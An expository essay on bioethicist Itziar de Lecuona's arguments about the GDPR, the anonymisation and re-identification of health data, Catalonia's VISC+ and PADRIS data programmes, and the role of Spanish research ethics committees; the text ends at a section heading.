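# Itziar de Lecuona on the GDPR, anonymisation and the secondary use of health data

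## Who Itziar de Lecuona is and what the law says about health data

Itziar de Lecuona, born in Barcelona in 1976, is a legal scholar and bioethicist at the University of Barcelona. She writes about how hospitals, universities and companies use patients' information for research, and about the committees responsible for protecting those patients. The subject involves both European data protection law, chiefly the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, and the older practice of research ethics, with its consent forms and review boards.

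De Lecuona earned a doctorate in law and a master's degree in bioethics and law at the same university, where she began her academic career in 2001. Her post, however, is in the Department of Medicine. Since 2014 she has helped run the Bioethics and Law Observatory, an interdisciplinary research centre that the legal philosopher María Casado founded in 1995. She was its deputy director until 2021, when she succeeded Casado as director. The Observatory reports that UNESCO appointed her in February 2026 to the university's Chair in Bioethics, which Casado had held since 2007.

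Much of what she argues comes from her committee work. According to her Bioethics and Law Observatory profile, *Itziar de Lecuona*, she sat on the research ethics committee of the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona from 2012 to 2020 and on the Bioethics Committee of Catalonia from 2015 to 2020. The GDPR took effect partway through both terms, so she reviewed research proposals before and after the rules changed. She also belongs to an expert group that advises the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR.

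De Lecuona repeatedly makes three arguments in her writing on health data, and she summarises them all in a leaflet for ethics committees, *Los comités de ética de la investigación (CEI)*. The first is that nobody can any longer guarantee anonymity to people whose data are used in research, because others can combine the many databases that hold information about them. The second is that consent alone cannot protect these people, since many consent procedures rely on the outdated assumption that the data are anonymous and will stay so. The third is that personal data should not be traded as merchandise, least of all in what she calls "data markets disguised as research and innovation in health".

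### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymised data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A record without a name can still be personal data if it describes a 91-year-old woman with a rare disease in a village of three hundred people, because a neighbour could identify her.

Before giving records to researchers, hospitals usually replace each patient's name with a code and keep the list that links codes to patients. This is pseudonymisation, which Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines as processing after which nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, provided that the holder keeps this information separately and protects it. Pseudonymised data are safer to handle, but the GDPR still applies to them. Under Recital 26, if someone could attribute them to a person using additional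 information, they count as information on an identifiable person.

Data are anonymised, by contrast, only if neither the holder nor anyone else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", which include singling out one individual in the file. The same recital says to consider the cost of identification, the time it would take, the technology available and how that technology is developing. Anonymity in the legal sense therefore depends on what exists outside the file as much as on what is in it. An unchanged dataset that passed the test ten years ago may fail it today if someone has since published another dataset that can be matched to it.

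The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, even when researchers use it. Once data count as anonymous, the patient loses the right to see them, object to their use or have them erased, and the holder no longer needs a legal basis or an impact assessment. An institution that can call its data anonymous escapes most of its obligations, so it has a strong reason to do so. If de Lecuona is right that nobody can guarantee anonymity, the GDPR applies to some of the research that institutions have treated as exempt.

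Spain's Biomedical Research Law, published in the official gazette as *Ley 14/2007, de 3 de julio, de Investigación biomédica* (2007), predates the GDPR by nine years and has its own definitions. It defines anonymised data much as the GDPR does, as data whose link to the person has been destroyed or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work to restore. But Article 3 defines coded data, an older name for pseudonymised data, as data *not* associated with an identified or identifiable person, whereas Recital 26 of the GDPR treats them as information about an identifiable person. The GDPR prevails where the two conflict, but a researcher who learned the 2007 terms might still tell patients that a coded record no longer counted as theirs.

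Lawyers also disagree about whether the same coded file can be personal data for the hospital that keeps the key and anonymous for a laboratory that has no realistic way of getting it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a version of this idea to the definition of personal data in Article 4(1), as part of its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the change. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they held that it went "far beyond a technical amendment" and would narrow the concept of personal data. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the present definition and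 add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council must now negotiate with the European Parliament, so the definition could still change. There is also no up-to-date official guidance on the boundary between personal and anonymous data. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) set up a team to speed up its guidelines on anonymisation, which it had yet to finish.

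### One hospital record, from the ward to a later study

An invented case shows how the remaining rules fit together. A 58-year-old woman is admitted to a public hospital in Barcelona with heart failure. Over nine days, the staff record her name, health card number, blood results, a scan and a note that she lives alone.

Article 9(1) of the GDPR forbids the processing of health data, along with genetic data, data on religious belief and a few other special categories. Article 9(2) lifts the ban in ten situations. One of them is medical care by people who owe a duty of professional secrecy, so the hospital can keep her record without asking her permission. (Her consent to an operation is a separate matter.) Like every user of personal data, the hospital also needs a legal basis from the general list in Article 6. For a public hospital, this will normally be a legal duty or its public task.

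Six years later, a research team at the hospital wants to know which heart failure patients return within a month of going home. It asks for forty thousand records, including hers. This is secondary use in the ordinary sense, though the GDPR does not use that phrase. Its nearest equivalent is "further processing". Becker, Chokoshvili and colleagues (2023) show in *Secondary Use of Personal Health Data* that the two terms do not always cover the same cases, which leaves researchers unsure what their obligations are and to whom.

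The first rule the team faces is purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), whoever collects personal data must do so for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Under the same article, research is presumed compatible with the original purpose as long as the researchers respect the safeguards in Article 89. If an insurer had asked for the records to set its premiums, the hospital would have had to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which the request would probably have failed. The hospital would have had to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, their sensitivity and what patients could reasonably expect.

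The presumption removes only one obstacle. Scholars and authorities have disagreed over whether research on old records needs a new legal basis. In *Study on the secondary use of personal data*, a survey of national laws written for the EDPB during the COVID-19 pandemic, Lalova, Kindt and colleagues concluded that a legal basis is always necessary but can be either the original one or a new one. The EDPB took a similar position in its draft guidelines on scientific research, which were open for comment until June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026), the draft lets researchers skip the separate compatibility test but still requires them to establish a lawful basis. Becker and colleagues go further and argue that researchers may face stricter obligations than most people in the field believe.

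Then Article 9 applies a second time. The exception for medical care allowed the woman's data into the record, but it does not cover a study of readmissions, so the team needs another exception. One realistic choice is to ask each patient for explicit consent, which is slow with forty thousand people, some of whom will have died or moved. The other is to use the exception for scientific research in Article 9(2)(j), which requires an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim and contains specific measures to protect the people concerned. Article 9(4) lets each country add further conditions for health data.

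As a result, the same study can be lawful without consent in one member state and unlawful in the next. Lalova and colleagues gathered information on 18 of the 30 countries they had aimed for and found no uniform approach. Some countries still required consent for clinical trials, although the EDPB and the European Commission had said that another legal basis could be used. Finland had set up a central authority that decides on requests for health and social data. The survey needs some caution because academics filled in the questionnaires, nobody checked the answers with the national authorities, and the findings are now several years old. Still, the lack of a uniform approach follows almost directly from the structure of Article 9. Spain's own rule was strict as written, since Article 5(3) of the 2007 law forbids using health data for any purpose the person did not consent to. The seventeenth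 additional provision of Spain's 2018 data protection law later allowed other routes.

The hospital could have asked the woman at admission to consent to future research on her record. Recital 33 accepts that researchers often cannot say exactly what they will study when they collect data, so it allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the research keeps to recognised ethical standards. This is called broad consent. A form that named research on heart disease would probably qualify, but one that covered any future use would not. Recitals guide the reading of the law but are not binding as its articles are, and the countries in the survey also differed on broad consent. The EDPB's 2026 draft accepts it if researchers add safeguards such as independent oversight. Pearl Cohen's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026) notes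 that researchers may also combine it with dynamic consent, which means asking participants for new decisions as the research develops.

If the team has its exception, Article 89 governs what the file may contain. The hospital has to keep the data to the minimum the study needs, so it replaces the name and card number with a code, turns the date of birth into an age and drops the note about living alone unless the researchers can explain why it matters. Article 89 would require the researchers to use data that no longer identify anyone if such data could answer their question, but here they can't, because the researchers have to connect a patient's first stay with her second. The file is pseudonymised, so the GDPR still applies to it.

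The woman should also be told about the study. Article 13 requires a hospital that collected data from its patients to inform them before it uses the data for a new purpose. A university team that received the file from the hospital would instead come under Article 14, which waives the duty where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly for research. Lalova and colleagues report that France and Italy required an outside team relying on this waiver to first obtain authorisation from the data protection authority.

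Before processing the records, the hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one wherever processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and it gives large-scale use of health data as an example. Forty thousand hospital records almost certainly meet that description, though one doctor's own list of patients would not. The hospital has to describe what it plans to do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients and set out how it will reduce them. If the risk remains high despite these measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the data protection authority before it starts.

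At the end, the team publishes a table of readmission rates by age group. Such a table is usually anonymous, so the GDPR no longer applies to it, but a cell containing a single patient could make that person identifiable and bring the table back under the GDPR.

### Research ethics committees in Spain

The GDPR never mentions research ethics committees. In Spain their authority comes from national law, above all the 2007 law. Article 2 requires a favourable committee report for any research project on human beings or their biological material, and Article 12 repeats that no such project may be authorised or go ahead without one.

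Article 12 also gives the committee the job of judging whether the researchers have the right qualifications and whether the project is feasible. Its members examine the project's methods, ethics and legality together, weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and oversee confidentiality. They may ask who is paying for a study and how much. The regional government accredits each committee after considering its independence from researchers and sponsors and its mix of disciplines. Members who have an interest in a project must stay out of the discussion and the vote. BOE's *Real Decreto 1090/2015, de 4 de diciembre* (2015) sets separate rules for trials of medicines and for the committees that review them.

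The 2007 law requires a committee's report for research that intervenes on people or uses their samples, but not for a project that only analyses existing records. This gap matters for the heart failure study. De Lecuona describes the committees' remit more widely, as research that involves people, their samples or their personal data. Her description matches current law for pseudonymised records, because the 2018 provision requires a committee's report for health research that uses them.

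De Lecuona points out that Spain created the committees to review trials of medicines and medical devices, and that they now receive proposals involving artificial intelligence, biometrics and very large datasets. She thinks they lack the knowledge to assess such projects and urgently need digital education. She wants them to bring in experts on pseudonymisation, to demand and study the impact assessment wherever the GDPR requires one, and to check that the information sheet tells patients who is responsible for their data. The GDPR places most of these duties on the hospital or the research team. De Lecuona wants the committee to verify that they have met them before the study starts, while it can still refuse approval.

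She also worries about universities. In 2025 she and José Luis Molina of the Autonomous University of Barcelona coordinated a journal issue on the ethics committees of universities and other public research bodies. The call for papers, which the Bioethics and Law Observatory published, described these committees as working without clear regulation and reviewing projects mainly because funding bodies ask for it.

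## Catalonia's VISC+ and PADRIS programmes and the sale of health data

In 2013 the Catalan government began planning VISC+, a programme to reuse the records of everyone in its public health system. The name comes from *Més Valor a la Informació de Salut de Catalunya* ("more value for Catalonia's health information"). The Agency for Health Quality and Assessment of Catalonia (AQuAS) took charge of the programme. The government dropped VISC+ in 2016 and approved a successor, PADRIS, in 2017.

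In the 2018 book chapter *El valor y el precio de los datos personales de salud*, de Lecuona and María Villalobos-Quesada, who was also at the University of Barcelona, treat the two programmes as an example of how a government can come to put a price on patients' data. Their account mostly agrees with the official documents but is imprecise in a few places.

### The plan for VISC+ and its defeat

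VISC+ would have linked databases that hospitals and health centres had built up for other purposes. The chapter names two of them. HC3, the shared clinical record, gives staff in one centre access to what another has recorded, and nearly every centre in the region belonged to it by 2016. SIDIAP, a database for primary care research, combines the electronic records of the Catalan Health Institute with other sources. When the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) reviewed the project, its *Dictamen en relación con el Proyecto para dar valor a la información* (2015) mentioned seven files, including hospital data, medicines dispensed, causes of death and the regional health survey. AQuAS would have removed identifying details and passed on what it called anonymous data.

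The first version was openly commercial. A private contractor would have built a catalogue of services, studied market demand and promoted the services to clients in Spain and abroad. According to a journal editorial by Gené Badia, Gallo de Puelles and de Lecuona (2018), *Big data y seguridad de la información*, the promoters designed the project in the worst years of the economic crisis and expected it to bring the health system about 25 million euros, or a little over three euros for each of its 7.5 million users.

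In its first opinion, in July 2014, APDCAT noted that it had no overall report explaining why the project was needed, what the alternatives were and how the anonymisation would work. That autumn the Catalan Parliament passed Motion 150/X, urging the government to suspend the tender until politicians, health professionals and experts had debated the plan.

In January 2015 the Bioethics and Law Observatory presented a critical report on health data and their sale, written by Llàcer, Casado and Buisan. De Lecuona belonged to the Observatory but did not write the report. An unsigned editorial in the Observatory's journal that month, *Comercializar los datos sanitarios* (2015), criticises the "monetisation" of personal data much as de Lecuona later did. The repository that holds the editorial lists the Observatory as the author, so it can only be cited for the Observatory's view.

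The government gave way in part. Under the March 2015 version, AQuAS would run VISC+ itself, an outside firm would supply only technical services, and the users would be public research centres in Catalonia. Macpherson (2015) reported early that year that the AQuAS board, which included well-known health economists, accepted the limits for the moment but wanted the original public-private project in full as soon as possible.

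APDCAT approved of the narrower scope. But it also examined the agreement under which the health department and two other public bodies had assigned the work to AQuAS, and found that it covered much more than VISC+. The agreement let AQuAS pass on identifiable data if patients consented. It listed purposes such as inspection, teaching and the management of health centres, and allowed any future file of interest to be added. It also included a statement that APDCAT knew of the arrangement, which APDCAT said was incorrect. This is better evidence for the two authors' concern about purposes than anything in their chapter, because the agreement allowed uses that the public description of the project left out.

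VISC+ also needed ethical backing, so its promoters went to the Bioethics Committee of Catalonia. The committee asked for changes to governance, purpose limitation, transparency and patients' rights over their data, and endorsed the project once the promoters accepted these changes. It saw VISC+ as an opportunity to improve the public health system through citizens' anonymous contribution. De Lecuona's term on the committee began that same year, 2015.

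De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada write that the government approved VISC+ discreetly at the start of the Easter holidays, which fits the date when the official gazette published the agreement with AQuAS, 1 April 2015, four days before Easter Sunday. They call the approval a legislative decision, and Gené Badia and colleagues attribute it to Parliament, but the agreement that APDCAT examined was an administrative one between public bodies.

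Parliament ended the project. In Motion 49/XI of 30 June 2016, the Parlament de Catalunya (2016) urged the government to stop VISC+ for good and described it as a project to commodify health data. It also asked the government to disclose and suspend the data transfers that AQuAS had already begun. By then elections had brought in a new government, which halted the tender and redesigned the programme.

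### PADRIS and the objections to it

Under the motion, AQuAS would manage a successor without private partners, and no data would be sold or transferred to private companies. Only centres in the CERCA network, a group of research institutes funded by the Catalan government, could use the data, and each project would need approval from an independent ethics committee. A public register would show who was carrying out and funding each project and, within six months of its end, what it had found.

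PADRIS follows much of this design but admits more users. Biocat's *Ministry of Health presents program so researchers can use data* lists CERCA centres, public university research centres, the health administration and the organisations that make up the public health system as eligible users. PADRIS excludes private research centres and for-profit companies. The 2018 chapter mentions only the CERCA centres, so it makes access look narrower than it was.

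The programme has since become a regular service. *The Value of Data for Citizens and Health Professionals*, an AQuAS presentation apparently from 2019, reports more than 170 completed projects, 60 in progress and a team of ten. Interreg Europe's *Data analysis for R&D in projects in health*, listed in April 2024, describes a yearly round in which research institutions propose projects and a committee assesses their relevance. Successful applicants can reuse and cross-reference data from the whole public health system.

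De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada doubt that a list of permitted institutions keeps commercial interests out. CERCA centres receive public money, but they also work with companies, and Spanish research policy encourages them to. When the authors wrote, AQuAS had not explained what would happen if a study had private funding or an outside firm helped process the data. Such a firm's employees might not owe patients the same duty of confidentiality as doctors do. The authors argued that, until AQuAS settled this, the data could still be commodified.

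They are right that a rule about who may apply does not determine who benefits. The register that Parliament wanted would at least reveal a private sponsor, although it would not exclude one. In a milder editorial, de Lecuona, Gené Badia and Gallo de Puelles conclude that the redesign leaves some questions unanswered but makes commercial exploitation harder.

The authors also thought that the public had too little say. AQuAS held three consultation exercises, two in Barcelona and one through an online form. The authors called these a good start, but wanted public involvement to continue throughout the programme and suggested that citizens might help set research priorities. They complained that nobody had debated the projects approved while VISC+ was active. They also thought the planners should have studied Iceland, where the state had granted a private company, deCODE Genetics, access to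 the population's medical and genetic data.

Parliament's 2016 motion asked for a single participatory event, open to health professionals and "the agents involved", and a campaign to tell all users of the health system how to object. The authors overstate this when they say that Parliament clearly required a process of popular inclusion. By the motion's standard, three exercises were not few. The case for a longer public debate has to rest on the authors' own reasons, chiefly that people whose records are included unless they object should have a say in how others use those records.

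Their last objection is that PADRIS, like VISC+ before it, relied too heavily on research ethics committees, whose lack of preparation de Lecuona also criticises elsewhere. The authors wanted the committees to include data scientists, partly because many problems in research on very large datasets are technical. They also wanted AQuAS to publish specific requirements for such projects.

### Why she wants personal data kept out of trade

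De Lecuona argues against commodifying health data because they describe a person's body, habits and prospects, and often those of relatives too. Anyone who trades in them is therefore trading in privacy. In the chapter with Villalobos-Quesada, she connects this to dignity. Buyers are interested only in a set of variables that has a price, not in the patient, and the two authors call this dehumanising.

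Under Spain's 2007 law, people who donate biological samples for research must do so free of charge and give up any claim to the profits. In *La tendencia a la mercantilización de partes del cuerpo humano*, de Lecuona (2017) argues that health data belong in the same category as samples and that both should stay outside commerce. The comparison is imperfect, since a sample can run out while a record can be copied without limit and the patient loses nothing tangible. But copying also makes a sale harder to undo, because the buyer can combine the copy with other data or pass it on, and the patient cannot get it back.

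Her next reason is that people give samples and data to research without payment because they expect the results to help others. She thinks anyone else who makes money from these donations exploits the donors' solidarity and damages trust in science. She defends a system in which nobody puts a price on the donation, though she is aware that some people would give donors a share of the profits. In the 2018 chapter, she and Villalobos-Quesada add that citizens will accept some risk, even that of re-identification, if nobody profits from their information. They cite no survey for this claim, though a survey could test it.

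The idea of a disguised market comes from her committee work. A committee may receive something that looks like a research project but mainly serves to gather data or samples for commercial use. Sponsors rarely ask a hospital directly to sell them patient files. In one of her examples, a multinational travel agency arranges participants' visits to the hospital and sends them an online questionnaire about their favourite food and whether they like to fly. Participants who live within walking distance do not need to answer, but may do so anyway because the form seems to be part of the study. The company then has a consumer profile of someone with, for instance, Parkinson's disease.

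Other examples involve biobanks, which store human samples for research. Intermediary companies offer a public biobank money to place its samples with clients and demand exclusive rights in return, although the donors were not paid. To distinguish such schemes from research, de Lecuona wants the committee to ask who will use the data, how, for what purpose and for how long. These questions are useful for publicly funded projects too. She doesn't name the projects behind her examples, so it is hard to judge how common the practice is.

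De Lecuona (2020), in *Aspectos éticos, legales y sociales del uso de la inteligencia artificial*, extends the argument to the COVID-19 pandemic, which she calls a perfect storm for disguised data markets because solidarity and fear made it hard to refuse. Developers who wanted a respected hospital to validate their algorithms brought hospitals many apps that assessed symptoms or offered emotional support. Many of these apps relied on questionnaires that collected a great deal of personal information. She also mentions hackathons, competitions in which outside programmers and data scientists develop algorithms, usually for a prize. She does not show that any particular hackathon led to a sale of data, but she worries that people from outside health research gain access to personal data in a setting that the rules for clinical trials were not written to cover.

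She is more specific about Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app that the Spanish government recommended. The public paid 330,537.52 euros for it, yet the government withheld the contract file, saying that publication might harm the commercial interests of Indra, which won the contract. De Lecuona also criticises the app's security flaws and the lack of a proper risk assessment. The case shows a public body putting a supplier's commercial interests ahead of citizens' ability to check what happened to their information, though it doesn't amount to trade in data.

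In July 2018 the press reported a 300 million dollar deal for genetics-based drug research between the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and 23andMe, which sells genetic tests directly to consumers. De Lecuona uses it to show how data from customers, who may have bought a test to learn about their ancestry or risk of a disease, can become valuable to another industry. She asks whether these customers still control their data. Since the companies announced both the deal and its purpose, her objection here must concern control or the payment itself, rather than a market disguised as research.

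De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada argue that safeguards should be in place from the design stage because punishing an offender afterwards does little good. In their view, the damage to fundamental rights is irreparable, and no compensation can make up for the exposure of someone's private and family life. Article 82 of the GDPR does entitle people to damages for non-material harm as well as financial loss. But damages cannot make an employer or insurer forget a diagnosis, and that is enough to support the case for early safeguards. The permanence of the harm does not by itself justify a ban on trade, because a free transfer between two public hospitals can expose a patient just as badly.

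### Companies, profit and the limits of her objection

There was a serious case for restoring the original VISC+, as the AQuAS board wanted to do. The health system had already collected the data, and its budget was under strain. European policy encouraged governments to open public information to commercial reuse, in the hope of creating jobs and making the economy more competitive. Companies develop most medicines, so a public institute that finds a promising pattern in patient records will usually need a company to turn it into a treatment. De Lecuona herself expects research on large datasets to reveal the side effects of medicines sooner and to make care more personal. A rule that keeps companies away from the records could delay some of those benefits.

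Recital 159 of the GDPR gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes privately funded research, so a pharmaceutical company can use the research provisions if it meets their conditions. A commercial motive therefore does not show that a project is a market in disguise, and a committee has to look at what the company will do with the data.

De Lecuona accepted much of this in 2017, when she wrote that research need not be entirely non-profit and described her chapter as favouring research on samples and large datasets "without hidden markets". The 2018 chapter also allows that outsiders may take part in analysing health data, and calls for them to be held to the same standard of confidentiality as health researchers. In these texts she opposes selling data and concealing the purposes for which it is used, but she does not rule out companies earning money from honest research.

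In her 2020 article she goes further, saying that the commodification of personal data should be prohibited and that states should ban profiting from them. This agrees with what she wrote before if it means only that nobody may sell a dataset. But if nobody may profit from using one either, the ban would rule out most drug development based on patient records, and she never says she wants that.

The English text of the guidelines for ethics committees that she coordinated for the Observatory in October 2020 calls data the "property of their owners". People can normally sell what they own, so this wording is hard to reconcile with a ban on trade and with her view, in the article of the same year, that privacy is a common good. This may be a translation problem. Her Spanish texts call the patient the *titular* of the data, which can mean the holder of a right as well as an owner. The 2018 chapter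 also criticises companies and public bodies for protecting their ownership of the data they store while they treat the patient as an object. A right to control one's data fits her argument much better than ownership does.

The difference matters in ordinary cases, such as a company asking the Barcelona hospital for its forty thousand heart failure records to build a tool that predicts readmissions. Suppose the company declares this purpose, accepts every safeguard and plans to sell the tool to other hospitals. The 2016 motion would bar the request because the company is private. De Lecuona's 2017 chapter suggests that a committee could approve it if the company paid nothing for the records and used them only for the tool. Under the ban she proposed in 2020, the answer would depend on whether income from the tool counts as profit from the data, which she does not specify.

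## The promise of anonymity in research protocols and consent forms

Under VISC+, AQuAS was going to give researchers data it called anonymous. Patients who join a hospital study often read the same promise of anonymity in the consent form. De Lecuona (2018), in *Evaluación de los aspectos metodológicos, éticos, legales y sociales de proyectos*, urged research ethics committees to stop accepting this promise. The public health journal *Gaceta Sanitaria* published the article online on 31 May 2018, six days after the GDPR began to apply.

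De Lecuona thought that consent procedures relied on an outdated assumption of lasting anonymity, so she told committees to replace every reference to anonymisation in research protocols and to abandon "completely useless" old concepts that create false security. In her view, committees should assume that someone could re-identify the participants and make researchers explain how they will deal with that.

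The English abstract of *Review of the methodological, ethical, legal and social issues of research projects* (2018) has "this era of deidentification" where the Spanish has *la era de la reidentificación*. De-identification means removing the names from a file, and re-identification means working out afterwards whose records they are, so the slip nearly reverses de Lecuona's meaning.

### How few details single a person out

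As evidence, de Lecuona writes that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to identify a very high percentage of people. She gives no figure but cites *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) by Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University.

Sweeney used 1990 US census counts of residents by age group and five-digit ZIP code. She compared each count with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date in that age group. Where there were more combinations than people, she counted everyone in the group as probably unique. By this method, 87% of the population (216 million of 248 million people) had a combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date that probably nobody else shared.

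The method overstates the figure, because some people share a birth date by chance even when there are more possible dates than people. Philippe Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated it from the 2000 census and got 63%. He got 0.2% when he used the year of birth instead of the full date.

A rough calculation shows why the full date matters so much. Imagine a postcode with 20,000 residents, all under 80 and spread evenly over the possible birth dates. Two sexes, 80 years and 365 days make 58,400 combinations. Sweeney's method would count all 20,000 residents as unique. But the chance that none of the other 19,999 shares a given resident's combination is

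(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71

so about 71% of them are unique. If the file has only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations with about 125 people in each, and almost nobody is unique. Real populations are less even than this. A village may have only one man born in 1931, and then the year alone gives him away.

A unique record in a file identifies someone only when it is connected to a name. In the 1990s Sweeney did this by buying the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and comparing it with hospital records that a state agency had released without names. Six voters had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Spain's electoral roll is not open to the public, so the same attack there would need another list, but a neighbour or an employer can make the connection without one.

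Health records also contain far more than three details. In the heart failure study described earlier, the hospital replaced each date of birth with an age, so the 58-year-old woman might share her age and sex with about 124 others in her postcode. If one in a hundred of them were hospitalised with heart failure that year, a neighbour who knows about her stay can probably pick out her record. Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation*, warn that the dates of hospital visits quickly become identifying too. They wrote this non-binding guideline for TEHDAS2, a joint project of European health agencies and research bodies.

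Researchers sometimes reply that their file is only a sample, so an outsider who finds a match cannot be sure it is the right person. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye (2019) tested this argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when most of the population is missing from the file. They estimated that an outsider could correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset using 15 demographic attributes.

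All these figures are for the United States, and they estimate how many people someone could single out, not how often anyone tries. By Golle's estimate, the three details de Lecuona mentions identify a majority of people, fewer than she implies. Her argument is stronger for hospital records, which usually contain many more details.

### Forms that promise anonymity for coded data

Two years later, De Lecuona (2020) returned to the subject in *Pautes per avaluar projectes de recerca i innovació en salut*, a set of guidelines for ethics committees with contributions from the Bioethics and Law Observatory's Opinion Group. She reports that researchers commonly and wrongly state in protocols, information sheets and consent forms that the data will be anonymous, when their own description of the work shows that they will only pseudonymise them. She does not say how many projects contained this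 error.

The error matters because the two words imply different rights. A patient who reads that her data will be anonymous can reasonably conclude that nobody will be able to trace the record to her, or find it again if she changes her mind. Both conclusions are wrong if the hospital has kept the key. De Lecuona wants participants to know that they can withdraw and that the team will then delete their information from the database. The team can do that only if it can find the record. A form that promises both anonymity and deletion on request therefore contradicts itself unless it states when the data will be anonymised, and committee members can spot this without technical training.

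De Lecuona writes that "words matter" and asks committees to explain the differences between anonymous, coded and pseudonymised data in their application forms. But listing coded and pseudonymised data separately may prolong the confusion created by the 2007 law's definition of coded data. A researcher who ticks "coded" could go on believing that the GDPR does not apply.

### What she would put in place of the promise

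De Lecuona wants committees to include data scientists, who would check the researchers' method of pseudonymisation before the committee approves a project. In her 2018 article, she adds that they could help tell whether an apparent ethical problem is really a technical one. In 2020, she also accepts independent advisers.

Such a person could catch a common shortcut that a committee of doctors, nurses and lawyers could easily approve. A team may replace each health card number with the output of a hash function, a formula that turns any number into a string of apparently random characters. Anyone who knows the formula and has a patient's card number can produce the same string and look for it in the file, even though nobody can run the formula backwards. Brinkmann and colleagues say that a plain hash does not even qualify as pseudonymisation. The team has to add a secret value before applying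 the formula and store that secret away from the data.

The data protection impact assessment should give the committee most of what it needs to judge the remaining risk. De Lecuona warns against treating it as a formality. She wants it to result in a plan for reducing the risks, which the team revises whenever it changes how it uses the data. She also asks for the data management plan, in which the principal investigator explains how the team will obtain and process the data and what will happen to them when the project ends. Reading these documents takes time, and de Lecuona acknowledged in 2018 that committee members did not have enough of it. She thought haste and complexity led committees to approve projects after a superficial review.

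She also wants committees to be able to trace the data and know who is responsible for them, who processes them on that person's behalf and who will have access at each stage, including subcontractors and recipients abroad. Details that mean nothing to the principal investigator may be valuable to the sponsor, which could be a bank, a mobile phone company or a food manufacturer. She suggests that researchers report during the project to a monitoring group that includes members of the public.

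De Lecuona's most demanding proposal, made in 2018, was that any linking of patient records with other databases should take place inside the health institution, and that hospitals should not outsource the supercomputing and cloud storage such research needs. The authorities would have to provide the equipment. This would directly reduce the risk of re-identification, because researchers who can use the file only on the hospital's computers cannot easily match it with a list of names at home. By 2020 she was complaining that Europe lacked the public infrastructure to store and share data. The guidelines allow an institution without a secure system to use an outside service if a contract protects the data. She singles out free online survey tools as a recurring example of bad practice, because many make money from the answers.

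Finally, researchers should tell participants that a risk of re-identification exists, and that risk should always be residual. De Lecuona considers clear information more important than an "obsession" with obtaining consent at every moment. In the heart failure study, an honest information sheet could say that the hospital will replace names with codes and keep the key from the researchers, but that someone who already knows a patient might still recognise her from her age, diagnosis and dates of admission. Some patients might refuse to take part after reading this, but that would be a poor reason to tell them something untrue. De Lecuona does not discuss such refusals in the article.

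### Whether anonymisation is still possible

In the 2020 guidelines, de Lecuona writes that "it is no longer possible to guarantee anonymity". She is right that it cannot be guaranteed, since nobody controls what others will publish later. But her 2018 instruction to remove every reference to anonymisation needs the stronger claim that anonymisation is no longer possible at all. She does not hold to that claim consistently. Under the guidelines, committees should check whether a project's data will be coded, pseudonymised or anonymous, which would be pointless if no data could be anonymous.

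Data can be anonymous under the GDPR even if a remote risk of re-identification remains, because Recital 26 covers only means of identification that are reasonably likely to be used. De Lecuona's condition that the risk of re-identification should be residual comes close to this test.

Coarse data can meet the standard for anonymity. Suppose the hospital reduces its forty thousand heart failure records to sex, one of eight age bands and whether the patient returned within a month. This gives 32 possible combinations, with an average of 1,250 records in each. The hospital would still have to find small groups, such as the very old, and merge them with others. After that, nobody could single out the 58-year-old woman. Researchers could still see how readmission varies with age, but they could no longer study the effect of a medicine or a second illness. Most worthwhile research using hospital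 records needs that kind of detail, and de Lecuona's scepticism is justified for such research.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe k-anonymity, a common standard for such files. Each record must look the same as at least k − 1 others on the details that an outsider might know. If k is 10, every combination of age, sex and postcode in the file must be shared by at least ten people. A file that meets this standard can still reveal sensitive information. If all ten men over 85 in a postcode have dementia, a neighbour can learn each man's diagnosis without knowing which record is his. A further standard, l-diversity, therefore requires some variety in the sensitive information within each group.

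The guideline supports de Lecuona on the permanence of anonymity. It states that anonymisation is neither binary nor permanent, that it almost always leaves some residual risk, and that anyone relying on it has to review that risk regularly. It adds that whole genome sequences may be identifying by their nature. On this view, a consent form that promises permanent anonymity would be hard to defend.

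But they also continue to use the category of anonymous data, which de Lecuona wanted committees to drop. They wrote the guideline for the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for sharing health records. Researchers will work on pseudonymised records in a closed computing environment and take away only anonymous results, which the official body in charge of access must check first. This arrangement resembles de Lecuona's proposal to keep the linking of records inside the institution, but it would not work without a usable definition of anonymous data. A protocol for such a study can properly describe its published tables as anonymous, but it should not describe the underlying records that way.

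### *EDPS v SRB* and the Digital Omnibus

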